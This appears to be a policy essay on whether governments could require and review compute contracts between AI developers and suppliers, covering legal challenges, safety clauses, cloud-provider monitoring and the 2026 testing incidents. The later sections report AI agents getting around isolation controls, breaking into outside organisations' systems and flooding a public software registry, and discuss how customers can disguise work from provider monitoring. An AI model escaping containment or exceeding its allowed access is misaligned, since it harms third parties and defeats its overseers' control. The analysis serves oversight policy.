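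*AGET Iraklis* (2016) is a closer parallel to content review. Greek officials could block mass redundancies after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the national economy. The Court of Justice accepted that a government may sometimes require approval for such decisions, but it rejected the Greek scheme because the criteria were too general for employers to tell when officials would refuse. A power to reject any "unsafe" compute contract would have the same weakness. The government could more easily defend a power to reject contracts that prevent a supplier from reporting stolen model weights.

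In the United Kingdom, Parliament can change private contracts by statute. Ministers and regulators can do so only under a power that Parliament has given them. Companies can use the Human Rights Act to challenge disproportionate interference with their property.

### Which American government may act?

States have passed most of the binding American laws on frontier AI. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that New York's law will take effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from acting separately. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

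An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override state law by statute, and agencies can do so through regulations Congress has authorised. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May 2026 that the task force existed but several other steps in the order had stalled. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC had no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May before a court could rule on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

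In March 2026, the White House also proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). The proposed framework would have let states keep general consumer-protection laws and make their own rules for buying AI. A state could still have required safety terms in its own contracts, but probably not in a contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI.

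Members of Congress have not agreed on how far to restrict state AI laws. The Senate once rejected a broad ban on such laws 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). That access would presumably have let the auditors read compute contracts, even if no government official did.

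The two members' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The ban might apply to a state law requiring developers to file their compute contracts, since that could count as risk transparency. It might not apply if the law instead required cloud providers to file them, because a company that only rents out machines is arguably not an AI developer.

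Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report described by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves this version's prospects. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law. States may therefore continue to legislate, subject to existing federal law and the constitutional limits.

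A state must also avoid excessively burdening trade with other states. Business groups argued that California's climate laws do this, alongside their free-speech claims. A filing requirement would be easier to defend if it covered only data centres in the state or developers doing substantial business there. A California duty to file a contract between a Texas data centre and a New York developer would be hard to justify.

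### Contracts governed by foreign law

Choosing foreign law for a contract does not normally exempt companies from a country's criminal law, export controls or filing duties. The choice determines which rules a judge applies to disputes between the parties, such as whether a supplier gave proper notice. Microsoft and G42 agreed to arbitrate in London, but both remain subject to American export rules when they handle controlled chips.

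Regulators have more trouble when the company and its documents are abroad. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use one of its main powers to make KBR, an American company with no British presence, produce documents it held overseas. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Competition and Markets Authority could demand documents from BMW and Volkswagen in Germany. Each ruling depended on the wording and purpose of the statute. Legislators who want regulators to obtain contracts held abroad by foreign companies should therefore say so in the law. The same applies in the United States, where courts presume that a federal law applies only at home unless Congress indicates otherwise.

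The EU's AI Act partly avoids the problem of getting documents from companies abroad. Developers outside the EU that offer general-purpose models there usually have to appoint a representative in the EU, who must supply documents when the AI Office makes a reasoned request. But a foreign law may forbid the disclosure. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. A US court can sometimes order a company to produce the data anyway, and without that approval the company has to violate either the order or Chinese law.

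### Testing a hypothetical filing statute

Suppose Congress required frontier developers and their suppliers to file every compute contract worth more than $1 billion with the Commerce Department within ten days of signing. The filings would be confidential and would include order forms, annexes and amendments. Congress would state that officials need the contracts to identify risks to security and the public. Companies could ask a court to review any penalty or follow-up demand before it took effect.

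This basic duty looks fairly secure against legal challenge. Its purpose and list of documents would satisfy *Morton Salt*, and the right to review would address most of the concern in *Patel*. Keeping the filings confidential would avoid most takings claims, especially if Congress exempted them from the Freedom of Information Act. The duty would hardly disturb existing contracts, since CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta already allow legally required disclosure.

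Congress might be tempted to add more ambitious provisions, and some would be easier to challenge.

| Added provision | Legal prospects | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may share filings with other named agencies | Fairly secure | Recipients must keep them confidential |
| Companies must explain how each clause affects catastrophic risk | Open to challenge | Compelled opinions, as in the climate and child-safety cases |
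| Suppliers must report what independent customers do with their models | Open to challenge | Information about other companies' conduct |
| Officials may publish contracts that companies filed in confidence | Open to challenge | Compensation for trade secrets |
| Every future contract must include a specified incident notice | Fairly secure | Congress must define the duty clearly |
| Officials may change any term they consider unsafe | Open to challenge | Vague criteria and the effect on existing contracts |

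The Supreme Court could still cast doubt on the basic duty to report if it takes the Oregon case. PhRMA argued in the lower courts that judges should presume every compulsory report to be compelled speech and apply strict scrutiny unless the report counts as commercial speech. If the justices agreed, the government would have to show either that a confidential compute contract was commercial speech or that there was no less intrusive way to get the information. The government would have a good argument that the contract is commercial speech, because it is itself a commercial transaction, but *Stolfi* and the xAI case both relied on the value of information to buyers, who would never see a confidential filing.

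## What can a reviewer learn about safety from a contract?

A filing law like the one imagined above would give officials complete compute contracts, but they would still have to judge what they can infer about danger from the text. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at one site from a cloud provider for five years. Under the contract, the developer may not use the chips to build weapons or attack other people's computers. Each company must tell the other about a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The provider must protect the developer's model weights to a standard set out in an annex, and it may suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes that a model is causing serious harm.

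| Safety term | What a reader learns from the text | Evidence of performance | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | Which uses break the contract, and what the provider can do about them | Records of training runs and of what users ask the model to do | The developer, and any customer that runs the model itself |
| 72-hour notice | What counts as an incident, who must tell whom, when the clock starts | Monitoring logs, time of discovery, copies of notices | Mostly the company that discovers the incident |
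| Security of weights | The standard, and which company protects what | Access logs, results of test break-ins, site inspections | The provider for the building and hardware, the developer for its software and passwords |
| Right to suspend | Who may stop the service, on what grounds, how fast | Drills, past suspensions, a list of other sites that run the model | The provider for its own site, the developer for the rest |

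Compliance with the use ban is hard to check. A reviewer can see from the text whether misuse lets the provider stop the service or, as in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, only claim money. But whether the developer keeps its promise depends on what it trains and what its users do, and the provider normally isn't allowed to look at records of either. Even an honest developer may not know whether it is complying, because customers can hide their purposes. Anthropic has told investors that some of its revenue comes from customers who break its terms.

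The effect of the notice clause depends heavily on when its deadline starts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the organisations had not noticed them (Fortune, 2026). A 72-hour deadline that ran from discovery would have left a supplier uninformed for about three months without anyone breaking the contract. A reviewer would therefore also want to know what each company does to detect incidents. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that California require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they don't benefit from failing to look for incidents. A contract could include the same requirement.

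The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that under California's law, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury. The EU's legal definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks may fall outside it. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. A contract can have the same gaps, and a reviewer could find them in a few minutes.

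A reviewer mainly learns from the security clause how the two companies have divided responsibility for security. If the provider supplies bare machines, it guards the building and the hardware while the developer controls the software. A promise of "industry-standard" protection gives an inspector little to test, and even a precise standard can go out of date in five years. An auditor's certificate helps, although it describes the site only as it was on the day of the visit.

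The main question about a right to suspend is whether the provider could use it in time. The provider would first have to notice that something was wrong. A reviewer would also want to know who can make the decision at night, and whether the provider has ever practised a suspension. Shutting down one site would not stop a model that also runs on three other clouds.

### What a cloud provider can see

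*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of what cloud providers can notice, though it is now more than two years old. It proposes that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as airlines do when they check passengers. Providers would secure the machines, keep records, verify some of what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Its case study is President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked, but most of the technical analysis doesn't depend on the order.

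Every provider has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. According to the paper, a provider could probably use this information to work out whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what kind of data the customer was training on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

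In the hypothetical contract, the provider therefore has almost no independent way to check the ban on weapons work. It could check a different clause, such as a duty to announce any training run above a certain size. Clauses about quantities are easier to enforce than clauses about purposes, and a reviewer could tell the parties this before they sign.

The paper listed evasion by customers who disguise their work as an unsolved problem. Telling training from ordinary use has probably become harder since 2024. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the results. During those attempts, the machines do much the same work as when the model answers users.

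Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let customers prove more detailed facts about their work without revealing sensitive data. Confidential computing uses hardware features that hide data from the machine's owner and can produce evidence of which software is running. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support a version of this. But the same features make it harder for a provider to inspect a suspicious job, and proof that a developer ran a safety test would not show that the test was any good.

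Contracts often allow a provider to see less than it technically could. Under the limits on usage statistics in its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may have given up the right to classify OpenAI's training runs. An official who read only the technical literature might expect CoreWeave to classify them.

### The reported GPT-4 test in India

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether two companies follow a safety procedure they have agreed on. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it and OpenAI had established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board two years earlier. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in products. Microsoft said they had applied the process to several frontier models, including GPT-4.

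Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 (in an article republished by the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and by his account it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

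Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Later accounts mostly support Kokotajlo. A book by the journalist Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly did not tell his directors about the test. He had also told them the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. *The New Yorker* later reported that OpenAI had advised against the India test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.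 These accounts may share some sources, and they conflict with Microsoft's denial, but *The New Yorker* drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents.

Public documents don't show whether Microsoft had a contractual duty to get the board's approval or whether the review was only a working practice. This matters because OpenAI could not have enforced a working practice in court. A reviewer with the full agreement could probably have found out quickly. But the agreement would not have shown which model Microsoft was testing in India. The best evidence of that was in Microsoft's own records of which model had answered which users. OpenAI was best placed to object, but it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

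Much of the story came out through Kokotajlo, a former employee, and a different kind of contract nearly prevented that. OpenAI employees who left risked losing their shares if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would remove the clause from its standard paperwork. Kokotajlo and other current and former employees wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. An official who reviewed only model licences and compute contracts would never see such agreements, though they can determine whether evidence of a company's broken promise gets out.

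### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Contract review would have been much more useful in some of these cases than in others, depending on whether the failure occurred within one company or between two.

LawAI describes OpenAI's July incident as an internal evaluation in which agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. If the evaluation was internal, OpenAI had no need to promise another company that those controls would work, and a reviewer would have had no such clause to examine. OpenAI's compute contracts could have shown officials at most which supplier was able to cut off the machines.

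Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) casts some doubt on this account. It reports that OpenAI's models, like those of the other two developers, were undergoing tests with Irregular, a start-up that evaluates AI systems for several leading developers. If so, OpenAI would have had a contract with an outside evaluator for a reviewer to read.

Irregular's part in the other cases is clearer. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, all involving Irregular's test environment. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A week later, a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar break-in, in a CNN report quoted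 by Willison (2026). According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, that it involved no sophisticated attack, and that no issues remained open.

A contract can help at this kind of boundary. Someone had to keep the test environment off the internet, someone had to check that it was offline, and someone had to monitor the models. If the contract didn't assign one of these jobs, a reviewer could have asked about it before the tests began. ComplexDiscovery advises organisations that buy AI models to ask similar questions, including who evaluates the model, what network boundaries govern the tests and how the contract allocates responsibility and liability.

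This probably would not have prevented the break-ins. The developers do not appear to have published their contracts with Irregular. Those contracts may well have explicitly required a sealed environment, but an engineer can still get a network setting wrong. The contracts would be more useful to investigators afterwards, particularly because the two developers' explanations differ. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between two companies, while Meta blamed only Irregular.

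Officials who held contracts from several developers might have noticed that the same evaluator appeared in more than one of them, which meant a single faulty set-up could affect several developers' models. European financial supervisors use their contract registers to find shared suppliers in this way. Officials could also have checked whether Irregular's confidentiality duties allowed it to warn one customer about a fault it had found while working for another.

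Notice clauses would have done little to help the organisations that the models broke into. Those organisations were not parties to the testing contracts, so they probably had no contractual right to be notified.

### What falls outside the file

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, train models in data centres they own, so officials would have no compute contract to review for that training. Heim and colleagues wanted their proposed rules to cover internal computing as well, so that a developer could not escape them by claiming it was not a customer. A law about contracts could not cover internal computing, and it might give developers another reason to buy data centres instead of renting them. A law that required companies to report large training runs could easily include runs in a developer's own data centres.

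The developer of an openly released model publishes the licence with it, so anyone can read the terms. But the developer does not know everyone who has downloaded a copy and cannot suspend their access, so a use restriction mainly affects people who are willing to obey it.

Side agreements can change a contract's effect without changing its text. In the hypothetical contract, the provider's sales director might assure the developer by email that nobody would use the suspension clause. A filing rule could cover "all related documents", as some existing rules do, but the companies would have to recognise that the email counts as a related document. Conduct can have a similar effect. A provider that has overlooked violations of a ban for three years may struggle to convince a judge that it can suddenly enforce it.

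A more ordinary difficulty is that parties amend their contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI changed important terms of their partnership three times in about 15 months. If the hypothetical five-year contract changed as often, a reviewer who read only the original would be relying on outdated terms for most of that period.

Terms that a contract incorporates by web link can change without an amendment. For example, if the ban on weapons work is in the provider's acceptable use policy and the contract only links to that policy, the provider could delete the ban for every customer in one edit, and the official's copy of the contract would not change. Officials could require a dated copy of each linked policy and notice of any change, but they would then receive many trivial edits along with the important ones.

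### What review would cost

A waiting period for compute contracts would be expensive because the machines lose value quickly and developers want them at once. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, a 45-day wait like the one for shipping agreements would have held up nearly $1.9 billion worth of computing power, some of which the developer might have used for safety testing. Officials could avoid the delay by accepting filings after signature, but then they could no longer object before the work began.

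Staffing looks affordable for a narrow scheme. If it received 200 filings a year, and two lawyers and an engineer each spent two weeks on every filing, the work would take 1,200 weeks, or about 26 full-time staff. These numbers are illustrative, and the engineers would be hard to recruit, since people who know how to secure a data centre can earn far more from the companies they would be reviewing. Inspecting sites and checking logs would take many more people than reading filings. A scheme without those checks would accumulate unread filings more slowly than Europe's did, but it would still know little about whether companies were meeting their contract terms.

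Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. An annex describing how a data centre protects model weights would be valuable to a thief, and an office holding every such annex would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Officials could leave the most sensitive pages with the companies and read them on the premises, as Federal Reserve examiners did at Amazon's data centre. That would be safer, but it would make contracts harder to compare.

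Review would also change how companies write their contracts. Once lawyers knew which clauses officials looked for, they would add a standard sentence on each subject, probably a promise of "appropriate safeguards" too vague to bind anyone. Some companies might even remove precise promises, because officials could more easily prove a breach of those than of vague ones. Reviewers could counter this by giving weight only to clauses that name a responsible person, set a deadline, or require a test and a record of its results, though a company could still run the test and ignore what it showed.

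### Who can stop a system and who must be told

Supporters of contract review can accept most of these criticisms, because some facts about safety appear only in the contract. Although a security clause is just a promise of future work, which the provider may not do, a suspension clause itself creates the right to suspend. An official who reads it carefully learns that this right exists, which no log or inspection would show.

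A contract can reveal limits on a company's safety commitments that its public documents omit. OpenAI's charter included a pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that came closer to building AGI safely. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, made this pledge his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival, according to Tech Brew, which drew on a *New Yorker* investigation and Amodei's notes. Someone who read only the charter would have thought that OpenAI could keep the pledge without Microsoft's consent.

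Officials could also read contracts this way to prepare for an emergency. For each frontier model, they could list the companies that run it, what each company may do without the developer's agreement, and how much warning it must give. For OpenAI's models on CoreWeave's machines, they would find the exception for binding demands from CoreWeave's regulators. They could then work out in advance which agency could issue such a demand and how fast.

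A reviewer could also learn who must be told about an accident. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July incident but not about one in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. If OpenAI's compute contracts had required it to tell its suppliers about attacks by its own agents, each supplier would have held a dated notice that an authority could demand. The main text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI contains no such duty, which is useful for an official to know before relying on a supplier to report an incident.

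A provider could cut the power to a machine without a contractual right to do so and argue about damages later, and in a bad enough emergency some providers would. But a night-shift manager deciding whether to disconnect a customer worth billions of dollars would probably first ask what the contract allowed.
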